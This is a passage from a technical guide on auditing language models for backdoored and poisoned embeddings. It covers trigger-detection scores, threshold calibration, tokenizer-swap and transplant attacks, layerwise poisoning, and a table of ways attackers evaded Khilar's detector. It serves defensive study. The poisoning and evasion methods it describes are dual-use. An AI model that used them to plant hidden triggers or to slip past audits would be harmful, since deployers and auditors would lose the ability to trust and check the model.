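The baseline is valid only if the clean models come from the same starting model and a similar training recipe. If the supplier trained at a higher learning rate and all row shifts doubled, "film" would score 12.7 in a clean model. When training recipes differed in Khilar's tests, the rule flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical size in clean models, the rule flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor. For row shifts, the auditor can divide by the model's median shift. If the attacker changed only a few rows, the median is zero, and the auditor can list the changed rows instead.

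A mismatch can also make the threshold too high. *CBD* (2023), a detector for backdoored classifiers, calibrates on clean models that the defender trains on a small dataset. Their scores vary more than those of fully trained models and include some very large values, so a threshold based on them can miss real backdoors. CBD allows for this by treating up to about a fifth of the calibration scores as outliers.

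The auditor should measure the threshold's error rate on clean models that were not used to set it, because the rate will look too low if the same models are used for both. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits its prompts this way, using 50 clean prompts to set a threshold and 50 others to count false positives.

The auditor should also write down the rule before looking at the suspect's scores. If the planned threshold is 12 and the auditor lowers it to 11 because a strange token scored 11.3, the measured error rate no longer applies. Even in research, it is hard to keep the choice of rule strictly separate from the test data. Khilar froze the rule before testing it on new trigger designs, but acknowledges that four of the eight designs had already influenced the choice of layers to read.

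### Why a score of 5 may be ordinary

If harmless tokens' z-scores were normally distributed, about one in 3.5 million would exceed five. Clean models with 50,000 tokens each would then produce about one false alarm per 70 models.

Row scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution closely, since a few harmless tokens often move much further than the rest. Distributions with many extreme values are called heavy-tailed. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve near the middle. If token scores followed it, about 81 of 50,000 harmless tokens would be more than five standard deviations above the mean in every clean model.

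Using only five clean models causes a similar problem, even if each token's shifts are normally distributed. Five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For some tokens, the values are close together by chance, so an ordinary shift in the suspect model gets a very high score. About 260 of 50,000 harmless tokens would score above 5 for this reason alone. Khilar reduces the effect by raising any standard deviation below the 20th percentile across all tokens to that percentile. With a minimum of 0.05, for example, "cf" would score 11.6 instead of 82 and still stand out.

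A z-score is therefore useful for ranking tokens, but its probability should be estimated from clean models. If the highest score in each of 19 clean models is between 9 and 14, a score of 8 in the suspect model is unremarkable, even though it would be very improbable under a normal distribution.

### Thresholds for different actions

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the auditor does with a flagged token. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of ignoring a real trigger. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the flag is correct exceeds

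$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

Resetting a row does very little harm. If missing a trigger is 10,000 times as harmful as resetting a clean row, the auditor should reset every row with more than a 0.01% chance of being poisoned. Zhang and colleagues reset 200 of BERT's 30,522 rows with E-PUR. If one of the 200 belongs to a trigger, the precision is 0.5%, which is 50 times the required minimum.

Rejecting a supplier's model costs far more. If a wrongful rejection costs 5,000 units, rejection is justified only when the probability of a backdoor exceeds one third. A statistical flag rarely makes a backdoor that likely. Suppose that one in 1,000 models in a public collection has a backdoor, and that a rule detects it every time but also flags 5% of clean models. The rule would flag the backdoored model and about 50 clean ones, so a flagged model would have about a 2% chance of being backdoored.

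| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Reasonable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the row | The model loses what fine-tuning taught it about one token | The top 200 tokens |
| Test the token automatically | A little computing time | The top few hundred tokens |
| Have a person investigate the token | Minutes or hours of work | The top 10 to 20 tokens |
| Reject the model | Loss of the model and a dispute with the supplier | No row score alone; a confirmed change in behaviour |

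### Confirming a flag

The easiest check is to look at the token's text and category. Padding rows, reserved tokens with a documented function and words typical of the fine-tuning data are lower priority, but an innocent explanation doesn't rule out poisoning.

The next step is to insert the token into clean inputs. Yang and colleagues recommend inserting every rare word in the vocabulary into sentences from a small clean test set and comparing the model's accuracy for each word. A trigger should make the model assign all the sentences to one class. In their sentiment experiments, clean models misclassified 2.9% to 9.0% of non-target sentences as the attacker's target class, and successful triggers raised this to about 100%.

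Overall accuracy can hide this effect. If 90% of the test sentences are positive, a trigger that makes every answer positive leaves accuracy at 90%. The auditor should count label changes separately for each class. Kurita and colleagues did this for every word in the vocabulary and plotted the results against word frequency. The triggers stood out among the rare words for film reviews and offensive posts. They were harder to identify for spam, where the attack worked only about 58% of the time.

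The test should cover common words as well as rare ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes backdoors with the triggers "please", "given" and "function". The word "given" occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions used for training, so a test limited to rare words would skip it.

A model that writes free text has no labels to count, so Patronus instead compares the model's internal vectors for whole texts. It confirms a trigger if adding the token changes a text's vector greatly (cosine similarity to the original below 0.4) and makes the vectors of different texts very similar (above 0.9). Nie and colleagues trained TrojFM to produce the same pattern. On a mixture of real triggers and normal words, the Patronus test was right 98.7% of the time. It is best suited to a shortlist, because a 1.3% error rate could mean 650 false alarms across 50,000 tokens.

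If the behaviour changes, the auditor repeats the test with control tokens that match the flagged one in category, frequency and length, inserting them at the same places in the same sentences. If ten other rare letter pairs also change many labels, the model is probably just sensitive to strange text. For an ordinary word, the controls should also have a similar meaning, since inserting "wonderful" can legitimately make a review more positive. The auditor can also test the flagged token on a clean fine-tune. If the clean model reacts in the same way, the suspect model's training is unlikely to be the cause.

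Finally, the auditor copies the suspect model, replaces the token's row in the copy with the row from the reference model, and repeats the insertion test. If the abnormal behaviour disappears, the changed row was necessary for it. If the behaviour persists, the token can still be a trigger, as it was when Zhang and colleagues restored rows after ordinary data poisoning. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the scored weights cause the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights that had revealed a trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

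Restoring the row requires a reference model. Replacing it with the padding token's row is a poor substitute because this can also stop a backdoor that is entirely in later layers.

| Result of insertion | Control tokens | After restoring the row | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change in one direction | No similar effect | Behaviour returns to normal | The token is a trigger, and its row is a necessary part of the backdoor |
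| Answers change in one direction | No similar effect | Behaviour persists | The token is a trigger, and other weights carry the backdoor |
| Answers change | Similar effect | Not informative | The model is sensitive to this kind of token |
| No change | No change | Not informative | A harmless token, part of a longer trigger, or a backdoor that affects a different task |

### Triggers made of several tokens

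Inserting tokens one at a time can miss a trigger that is a phrase. Kurita and colleagues expected triggers of several words to require better defences, and such triggers do work. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes 16 backdoors trained into a model with 8 billion parameters. Twelve used phrases of two or three tokens, and four used the single token "sudo". All 16 succeeded at least 93% of the time with the trigger and at most 13% of the time without it.

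A row score may identify only part of a trigger phrase. Khilar's method returned "ledger" for the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:". Khilar expects an auditor to find the rest within minutes by testing obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to try with "ledger".

A better approach is to test combinations of the flagged tokens. Twenty tokens form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. With 50 test sentences each, the pairs take 19,000 runs and the triples 342,000. This works only if the scores have flagged every part of the phrase. Testing all pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead would mean 2.5 billion combinations. If "ledger" is the only flagged token and the training data is available, the auditor can also search the data for it.

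### Testing a model through an API

Many commercial models are available only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns answers but doesn't reveal the embedding matrix. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) shows how to search for anomalous tokens in such models. Waligóra asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeat each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely first tokens of each answer.

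A normal token produces a confident answer. The average probability of the most likely answer was 97.85%. AnomaLLMy marks a token as a candidate if the model's answer meets any of three conditions:

- The entropy of the top five probabilities is above 1.
- The model gives more than 10% probability to answers outside the top five.
- The most likely answer is less than 50 percentage points ahead of the next one.

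Waligóra then asked the model to repeat each candidate ten times with random sampling. He confirmed 478 anomalies and counted 1,143 false positives, a precision of 29%. For 413 of the confirmed tokens, most of the answers were wrong. Many false positives were harmless variations in spaces or capital letters. The whole search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

The anomalies can affect ordinary tasks. When Waligóra asked about a short program with a function named "atrigesimal", the model called it by five different wrong names, though it still predicted the program's output correctly. He suggests that such tokens rarely appeared in GPT-4's training data, but he couldn't check this without access to it.

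Like GlitchHunter, AnomaLLMy can miss a backdoor trigger, because the model may repeat the trigger perfectly. Waligóra ran the second test only on the candidates, so the number of anomalies he missed is unknown. The method also requires an API that returns probabilities.

The insertion test needs only the model's answers, so it also works through an API, but much more slowly. AnomaLLMy's first scan used one prompt per token and took 18 hours. At the same speed, inserting every token into 50 sentences would take about 37 days. Without access to the weights, the auditor also can't restore an embedding row to check whether that row causes the behaviour.

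### A worked audit record

In this hypothetical case, a company wants to use a supplier's film review classifier, which was fine-tuned from a public model whose vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The auditor trains 34 clean models from the same public model, using the training settings the supplier documented. Five are used to set each token's baseline, 19 to set the threshold and ten to test it.

| Step | Entry in the record |
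|---|---|
| Decision to support | Whether to deploy the model. A row score can only trigger further tests; rejection requires a confirmed change in behaviour. |
| Files | Checksums of both models; same tokenizer and number format; rows matched by token text. |
| Rule, fixed in advance | Standardised row shift, with the threshold at the highest token score in the 19 clean models. A token fails the insertion test if at least 25 of 50 negative reviews become positive and no control exceeds ten. |
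| Calibration | Threshold 14.2. One of the ten held-out clean models exceeded it, with a score of 14.9. |
| Flags | "cf" (58.3), reserved token 12 (21.0), "sequel" (17.6). |
| Text and category | "cf" is a rare letter pair with no documented purpose. The supplier uses reserved token 12 to separate titles from reviews. "sequel" is common in film reviews. |
| Insertion | Positive labels among 50 negative reviews: 3 without an insertion, 50 with "cf", 4 with reserved token 12, 2 with "sequel". |
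| Controls | Ten other rare letter pairs: 2 to 5 positive labels. "cf" in a clean model: 4. |
| Combinations | Reserved token 12 and "sequel" together, in both orders: 3 and 4 positive labels. |
| Row restoration | After restoring the row of "cf": 4 positive labels. After restoring a control token's row instead: still 50 with "cf". |
| Decision | Reject this version. Send the results to the supplier and request the training data and an explanation. |
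| Open questions | Who changed the row, and why; whether the model has triggers that the row score didn't flag. |

The false alarm among the held-out models is no reason to distrust the threshold, because a rule that flags 5% of clean models has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten. Exceeding 14.2 is still weak evidence, since a clean model did so and two of the suspect's three flags turned out to have ordinary explanations. The rejection is based on the difference between 50 positive labels with "cf" and at most five with the controls.

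If the model had labelled 49 of the 50 reviews positive even after the auditor restored the row, the company should still reject the model. The recorded finding would be that the backdoor doesn't depend on the changed row, so the supplier couldn't repair the model by replacing the embedding matrix. If "cf" had changed no labels, the correct entry would be "no single-token trigger confirmed for review labels", and the company would need evidence from other checks before trusting the model.

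## Poisoning that leaves embedding rows looking normal

A normal-looking embedding matrix doesn't rule out a backdoor, because many backdoors don't depend on the matrix. An attacker can change the tokenizer so that a word selects a different row, or change the layers that process the rows afterwards. A planted row can also be harmless in the audited model and become harmful only after someone converts it for another model. Each of these cases needs a different check.

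### A tokenizer that selects the wrong row

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to create backdoors without changing any weights. The attack, TFLexAttack, alters the tokenizer's dictionary, which maps each token's text to a row number. In the substitution version, a trigger word selects another word's row. In the insertion version, the tokenizer adds an extra token next to the trigger word.

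One of their examples is a sentence that calls a politician one of the most unpopular presidents in U.S. history. A BERT sentiment classifier labels it negative with the original tokenizer and positive with the altered one, which changes one token number in the input from 19657 to 2759. With the same change, a translation model translates "unpopular" into the Chinese word for "popular", so the altered tokenizer evidently maps "unpopular" to the embedding row for "popular".

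Huang and colleagues tested nine language models on three kinds of task:

| Task | Success with substitution | Success with insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 78% to 87% | 70% to 97% |
| Recognising names in text | 100% | 80% to 92% |
| Translation | 100% | 100% |

The 100% result for recognising names is unsurprising, because the model never receives the name it is supposed to find. The success rates on film reviews are all multiples of 1/32, so the test set probably had only 32 sentences with triggers. A difference of about three points would then be a single sentence.

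In sentiment classification, substitution lowered the score on clean text by only 0.74 points on average. This loss probably arises because the two words trade places, so the model also misreads texts that contain the other word. Translation quality was exactly the same on texts without the triggers.

The attack doesn't change the embedding matrix, so searches for duplicates, clusters and unusual row lengths give the same results as for the clean model. The test for unreachable tokens doesn't detect the attack either, because if "popular" and "unpopular" have swapped token IDs, decoding either ID and tokenizing the result still returns the same ID.

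An auditor can detect the swap by comparing the suspect model with a reference model and matching rows by token text. Suppose the reference row for "popular" is (2, 1, 0) and the row for "unpopular" is (−1, 1, 1). In the suspect model, "popular" maps to (−1, 1, 1) and "unpopular" maps to (2, 1, 0). The rows have shifted by (−3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), which have the same length and opposite directions. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a pair.

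This works only if the auditor reads the suspect's matrix with the suspect's own tokenizer. Using the trusted tokenizer for both models may seem safer, but it would make every shift zero and hide the attack. Row shifts also don't reveal changes to other parts of the tokenizer, such as the rules for merging pieces or cleaning up text. The auditor should therefore compare the tokenizers directly:

1. Compare the checksums of all tokenizer files with those of the original developer's files.
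2. If they differ, compare the dictionaries, merge rules, special tokens and text-cleaning rules entry by entry.
3. Tokenize a large text sample with both tokenizers, and list every word for which the token numbers differ.

If a supplier added tokens for a new language, its files will differ for a good reason, but the older entries should still match. The text sample should include many names of people, companies and products, since the triggers in these experiments included "Reuters", "Clinton" and "Japan". The third step can't find a trigger missing from the sample, so it doesn't replace the second.

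Huang and colleagues also suggest that websites hosting models could verify uploaders' identities or test each model on many inputs. They warn that such testing would be expensive and couldn't guarantee success.

### Rows that become harmful in another model

Developers sometimes combine models that have different vocabularies. In a tokenizer transplant, a tool creates rows in one model (the recipient) for tokens that only another model (the donor) has. A common approach describes the donor's row as a weighted mixture of the rows for tokens that both models share. It then applies the same weights to the recipient's rows:

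$$x_{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, d_j \qquad x_{\text{recipient}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, r_j$$

Here $d_j$ and $r_j$ are the vectors for shared token $j$ in the donor and the recipient, and $\beta_j$ is its weight. For example, if the donor's row for "espresso" is roughly 0.6 times its row for "coffee" plus 0.4 times its row for "Italian", the tool mixes the recipient's rows for "coffee" and "Italian" in the same proportions.

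The two models arrange their rows differently, so the same weights can produce an inconspicuous vector in the donor and a dominant one in the recipient. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a donor with one planted token. After the transplant, the recipient keeps writing that token in answers to ordinary prompts, with no special input needed to trigger it.

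They measured the share of answers that contained the planted token on three sets of prompts. In 10 of 20 pairs of small models, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on at least one set, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. The attack also worked on most of 13 recipients from five model families, using the same Gemma-2-2B donor with a different planted row for each recipient. The token appeared in more than 99% of answers from eight of these recipients and never in more than 3% of the donor's.

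The damage varied between pairs. One recipient model produced only the planted token. In another, the token appeared in 96.5% of answers and made up about a quarter of their text. Those answers were still fairly readable. Since the attacker chooses the token's spelling, it could be an insult or a hidden mark that identifies the model's output.

Standard tests on the donor didn't reveal the planted token, but one of the examples is weak evidence. The Ministral-3B donor scored 0.24 on a multiple-choice knowledge test both before and after the change. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the test could show little loss of performance.

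### Why a filter with one score can fail

Liu and colleagues checked whether the planted rows were outliers in the donor's matrix. The rows' principal-direction residuals, described earlier, were in the middle of the distribution.

They also tried Magikarp, a scanner that looks for the two signs Land and Bartolo used to find under-trained tokens. Its test for similarity to known unused tokens missed the planted token in all 20 pairs, and its test for short rows flagged the token in only five. Even those five flags would be hard to use, because the scanner flags the shortest 1% of rows, which is 2,560 tokens in a vocabulary of 256,000.

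These failures follow from a more general limit on any filter that computes one number for each row, such as its length, and rejects rows whose number falls in a chosen range. Suppose an attacker can adjust a planted row to move its number through most of the range found among ordinary tokens without weakening the row's effect. The attacker can then choose rows whose numbers are distributed almost exactly like those of ordinary tokens.

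Let $\delta$ be the largest share of planted rows that the filter may miss, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ordinary tokens whose numbers the attacker can't imitate. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{share of ordinary tokens rejected} \ge 1-\delta-\varepsilon$$

For example, if the attacker can't imitate 2% of ordinary tokens, a filter that catches 90% of the planted rows must also reject at least 88% of the ordinary vocabulary, which is hardly better than rejecting tokens at random.

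Combining several scores helps only if the attacker can't control all of them at once. This limit also assumes, for each pair of models, that the attacker has enough freedom to adjust the row. It doesn't apply to tests of behaviour, because those measure more than the row.

Comparing the donor with a trusted copy can avoid the limit too. If nobody was supposed to change the donor, all legitimate row shifts are zero, so a planted row would stand out by its nonzero shift. The planted token in these experiments was an extra vocabulary entry, which the comparison would reveal immediately. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead reuse a reserved token to keep the vocabulary size the same. That token's row would still differ from the trusted copy.

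### Auditing the recipient after a transplant

The donor behaves normally, so the auditor has to test the recipient after the conversion. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing its behaviour before and after:

- **General ability:** Run the same tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning on both versions. Look for a sharp drop in quality, much worse predictions on ordinary text, or answers that repeat themselves.
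- **Token frequencies:** Generate answers to a varied set of prompts, count how many contain each token, and rank the tokens by the increase. A harmless transplant usually spreads small changes over many related words. A planted row makes one token, or a small group, much more frequent.
- **Empty prompts:** Give the model a single space or a common opening phrase. The most likely next tokens should be common words, so a rare token at the top is suspicious.
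- **Different settings:** Repeat the tests with unrelated prompts, paraphrases and several levels of randomness in the output. A token that remains likely throughout needs investigation.

A new token didn't exist in the recipient before the transplant, so the earlier count has to be a count of its text. Some increase is normal if the new token stands for a common word.

If the changes are small and spread out, Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the transplant with different settings. If one token dominates the answers, they advise quarantining the result, discarding the donor's files and starting again with a trusted donor or another conversion method.

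They also prove a guarantee for a stricter test, which rejects a new token if the recipient too often gives it a high probability. Suppose the auditor calls a probability of at least $q$ high and rejects any token that reaches it in a share $\delta$ or more of the tested positions. If the prompts in actual use resemble the test prompts, a token that passes will appear in at most this share of answers with $T$ tokens:

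$$1-(1-q)^T+\delta T$$

With $q$ and $\delta$ both at 0.0001 and answers of 256 tokens, the limit is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent positions, none with a high probability. The test is too strict for common words because it would reject any new token that is a plausible continuation even once in 10,000 positions. It is better suited to new tokens that should almost never appear.

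Fine-tuning or merging the recipient model doesn't reliably remove the problem. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two affected models with LoRA on three datasets. The planted token became rare mainly in answers to prompts that resembled the training data. When the models continued encyclopedia text, it still appeared in more than 87% of outputs. Merging an affected model with a clean one didn't help either. The clean model has no row for the planted token, so the merged model gets the planted row.

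### Backdoors that later layers learn

A model can also learn to react to a trigger whose embedding row hasn't changed. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, trained the first layers after the embedding matrix to recognise the trigger. They chose these layers because a victim's fine-tuning mostly changes the higher layers, where earlier attacks had placed much of the backdoor.

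The method helped when the victim fine-tuned BERT on film review sentences at a high learning rate. When the reviews contained the trigger, the model assigned 56.5% of those from the other class to the attacker's class. The rate was 8.9% for a clean model and 18.0% for RIPPLe, the training method of Kurita and colleagues. The comparison didn't include embedding surgery, which Kurita and colleagues combined with RIPPLe in their full attack.

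The advantage depended on the data. When the attacker used short review sentences and the victim fine-tuned on full reviews, the rate was only 15.0%, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. On spam emails, ordinary poisoning survived just as well as the layerwise version (82.1% against 81.2%).

Li and colleagues also made their triggers harder to find by using pairs of tokens. In one example, the model still labels a positive review positive with 98% confidence when "cf" is inserted, but labels it negative with 99% confidence when "bb" is inserted too. In the film review experiment, pairs worked almost as well as single tokens (54.5%), though accuracy on clean text was about two points lower. If the training also leaves the embedding matrix unchanged, the auditor has no suspicious rows from which to choose pairs to test.

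### Finding a trigger in the changes to other weights

Khilar tested backdoors only in models with frozen embeddings, so every row shift was zero and E-PUR had nothing to rank. The backdoors still worked on almost every prompt with the trigger. To find them, Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in early layers affect each token.

The auditor first runs the trusted base model to get an average vector for each token at a given layer. To do this, the auditor places each token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for 50,000 tokens. The auditor can reuse the averages for every later suspect model and never has to run the suspect models themselves.

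Next, the auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. If $\Delta W$ is the difference in one weight matrix and $x_l(k)$ is the average vector for token $k$ at layer $l$, the token's raw score is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\,x_l(k)\|$$

over the matrices that receive the vector. A high score means that training changed the layer's reaction to that token a lot. For example, suppose that

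$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A token with the vector (2, 0) gets a score of 0.2, while one with the vector (0, 2) gets a score of 1. Both vectors have length 2, but the change in weights affects the second token five times as much.

Raw scores are misleading because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to strengthen the same directions. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each token's score against at least five clean fine-tunes, as described earlier for row shifts. On three trigger designs where both scores were tested, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

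The method calculates this score at ten places, the attention and feed-forward parts of every second layer from 0 to 8, and keeps each token's highest value. It then returns the highest-scoring token made of at least three letters. This filter removes a lot of punctuation and word fragments, but it also prevents the method from finding a trigger made only of digits or very short pieces.

### How well the method works, and against whom

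The method returned a token from the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which has a rather different design. The 14 models used only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, so the evidence is less varied than it would be with 14 different phrases. The method also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned its task poorly.

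The same score can also be used to check whether a model has any backdoor. After the earlier correction for different training recipes, it flagged none of six clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

Attackers who know about the method can make it fail. Khilar built several such attacks:

| What the attacker did | Trigger token returned |
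|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 models |
| Kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguised those layers as normally trained | 10 of 12 |
| Kept the backdoor out of all the scanned layers | 4 of 8 |
| Also disguised those layers | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

Attackers could often avoid detection without weakening the backdoor. One way of disguising all the scanned layers destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left it fully effective in all eight. Models trained to keep the detection score low also had fully effective backdoors and normal accuracy on clean prompts. That attack requires no secret information, because the score depends on a public base model.

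Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem. In one model with a deep backdoor, a scan of layers 14 to 18 ranked the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models, and these can exceed the trigger's score in other layers. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each score by the highest value in a clean model. The correction lowered the scan's success rate on ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 from eight of eight to three of eight, because the layers with the highest clean scores also had the strongest trigger signal.

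In all eight models trained to keep the score low, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual places, although it didn't have the highest score overall. An auditor who listed the top token from each place would have included the trigger. But Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms a longer list would produce in clean models, so this isn't yet a tested defence.

### A trace of the backdoor, not its cause

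The attack success rate was still 0.97 after Khilar restored all the scanned weights. Further tests showed that the behaviour was spread over several layers. Restoring any four neighbouring layers didn't remove it, and the auditor had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during an attempt to disguise it, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

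Knowing the token is useful even if the auditor can't find the cause. In six models, deleting the returned token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without lowering clean accuracy. In another set of 17 models, one pass of additional training on clean data, a common response to a suspected backdoor, left the rate at 0.99.

All these results come from small models and one synthetic task, the questions about capital cities. The largest model tested with the standardised score had about 0.5 billion parameters. The trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples, a much higher share than an attacker could reach by slipping a few examples into a large dataset. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the raw score ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th. Nobody has tested the standardised score at that size, but it might do better, since it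 found triggers in GPT-2-medium that the raw score missed.

### What cryptography can rule out

Khilar summarises three results proving that some backdoors can't be found by examining a network's weights. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models in 2026. That same year, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't find the backdoor.

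These results also limit methods that try to identify the trigger, and no improvement to an embedding check or to Khilar's score can remove that limit. If a method could reliably find the trigger in such a network, the auditor could confirm it by running the model, which would make the backdoor detectable.

However, all three results assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. They don't show that a backdoor is undetectable when the attacker only supplies poisoned training examples. Kaneko argued in 2026 that such backdoors can't have the same protection, because ordinary training can install one only by learning from examples how to recognise the trigger, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any rule that training can learn.

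Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as a practical example of this argument. Even if Kaneko is right that the information is available in principle, the auditor still has to find a calculation that extracts it. A particular test can therefore miss a backdoor, as it did in the models trained to keep the trigger's score low.

How far a clean result can be trusted therefore depends on what the attacker could change. If outsiders could only contribute training examples, better tests of the weights may eventually find what current ones miss. But an untrusted supplier that produced the weight file may have constructed the weights directly, and then there may be no test that can rule out a backdoor. A company that can't accept this risk would have to fine-tune a trusted base model on data it has checked.

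## Where the check fits among other poisoning defences

An embedding check inspects one table in a finished model, so it can only be part of a defence against poisoning. It can reveal a trigger row that someone edited directly, which a training-data filter would miss because the edit leaves no trace in the data. But it often misses backdoors that a model learned from poisoned examples or received through an adapter. Other defences, applied at stages from data collection to the model's use, can catch some of these.

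### Filtering the training data

Before training, a developer can record where each document came from and remove suspicious ones. Only someone who holds the data can do this, and the filter has to be very thorough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned from poisoned documents to write gibberish after the trigger word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

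The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. After 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from English to German in response to a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

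A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents therefore forces the attacker to plant about 2,500 instead of 250. That may still be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. However, a data filter can tolerate many more false alarms than an embedding check. If it wrongly removes 0.1% of 260 million documents, the developer will hardly notice the loss of 260,000 clean ones.

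The gibberish in these experiments should be easy to find, because a language model predicts it very badly. Examples that answer an English question in German, or comply with a harmful request, are harder to find because they are made of normal sentences. Data filtering can't completely rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who optimised training text so that a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the data.

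### Whether 250 documents mark the embedding rows

Souly and colleagues describe how the poisoned models behaved but report no analysis of the triggers' embedding rows. An embedding check might well find nothing in the models they trained from scratch, because those models have no earlier trained version to compute row shifts from. The tokenizer also probably splits the trigger into several pieces, and all the other text containing those pieces updates their rows too.

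Another of their experiments would be a better test. They continued training a published checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The trigger was the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Because the original checkpoint can serve as a reference model, someone could compare the embedding rows before and after the poisoned training and see where the trigger's tokens rank.

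### Monitoring the training run

A developer can save checkpoints during training and use each one as the reference for the next. Each comparison then covers a short period of training, so an unexpected row shift points to the data used in that period. This requires access to the training run, storage for the checkpoints and repeated testing. A developer who distrusts a dataset can use Jiang and colleagues' embedding-only training to look for triggers in it before the main run.

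The Pythia experiments are a reason to test checkpoints soon after new data enters the run. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed these false reactions, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is therefore more likely to set off the backdoor by accident at an early checkpoint. Souly and colleagues didn't test early checking as a defence.

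Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer can't write them without knowing what the backdoor does. One pass of ordinary clean training left Khilar's backdoors almost fully effective.

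### Context embeddings instead of token rows

A token's row is the same in every text, while a context embedding is a vector that the model computes for a whole input. The context embedding depends on every word in the input and on the learned weights of every layer up to that point. A backdoor in later layers can therefore change the context embedding of every sentence that contains "cf" without changing the row for "cf".

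Two defences from 2018 use this effect to find poisoned training examples. Both were designed for classifiers, and both need the training data and a model trained on it. The first is spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry. Take all training examples with the same label, and let $r_i$ be the context embedding of example $i$ and $\bar r$ their average. The method finds the direction $v$, of length 1, in which these embeddings vary most, and gives each example the score

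$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the poisoned examples form a group that lies far enough from the others to determine the direction $v$.

Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, also handles each label separately. It compresses the vectors from the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, it may contain the poisoned examples. To check, the developer trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify those examples. If the model mostly assigns them a different label from the one in the data, an attacker probably mislabelled them.

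Both methods struggle when very few examples are poisoned. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at distance $D$ from the rest. The group adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

to the variance in its direction. If clean examples have a standard deviation of at most 1 in any direction and hardly vary in this one, a 5% share dominates once $D$ exceeds about 4.6. At a share of 0.00016%, $D$ would have to exceed about 790. Pretraining text also has no labels by which to divide it, so neither method is a natural defence against an attack with 250 documents.

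In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) compared context embeddings with stored weights in two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. They fine-tuned both to recognise vulnerable C functions, once on clean data and once on data in which renamed variables served as triggers. The backdoors worked 99.10% of the time in CodeBERT and 98.12% in CodeT5.

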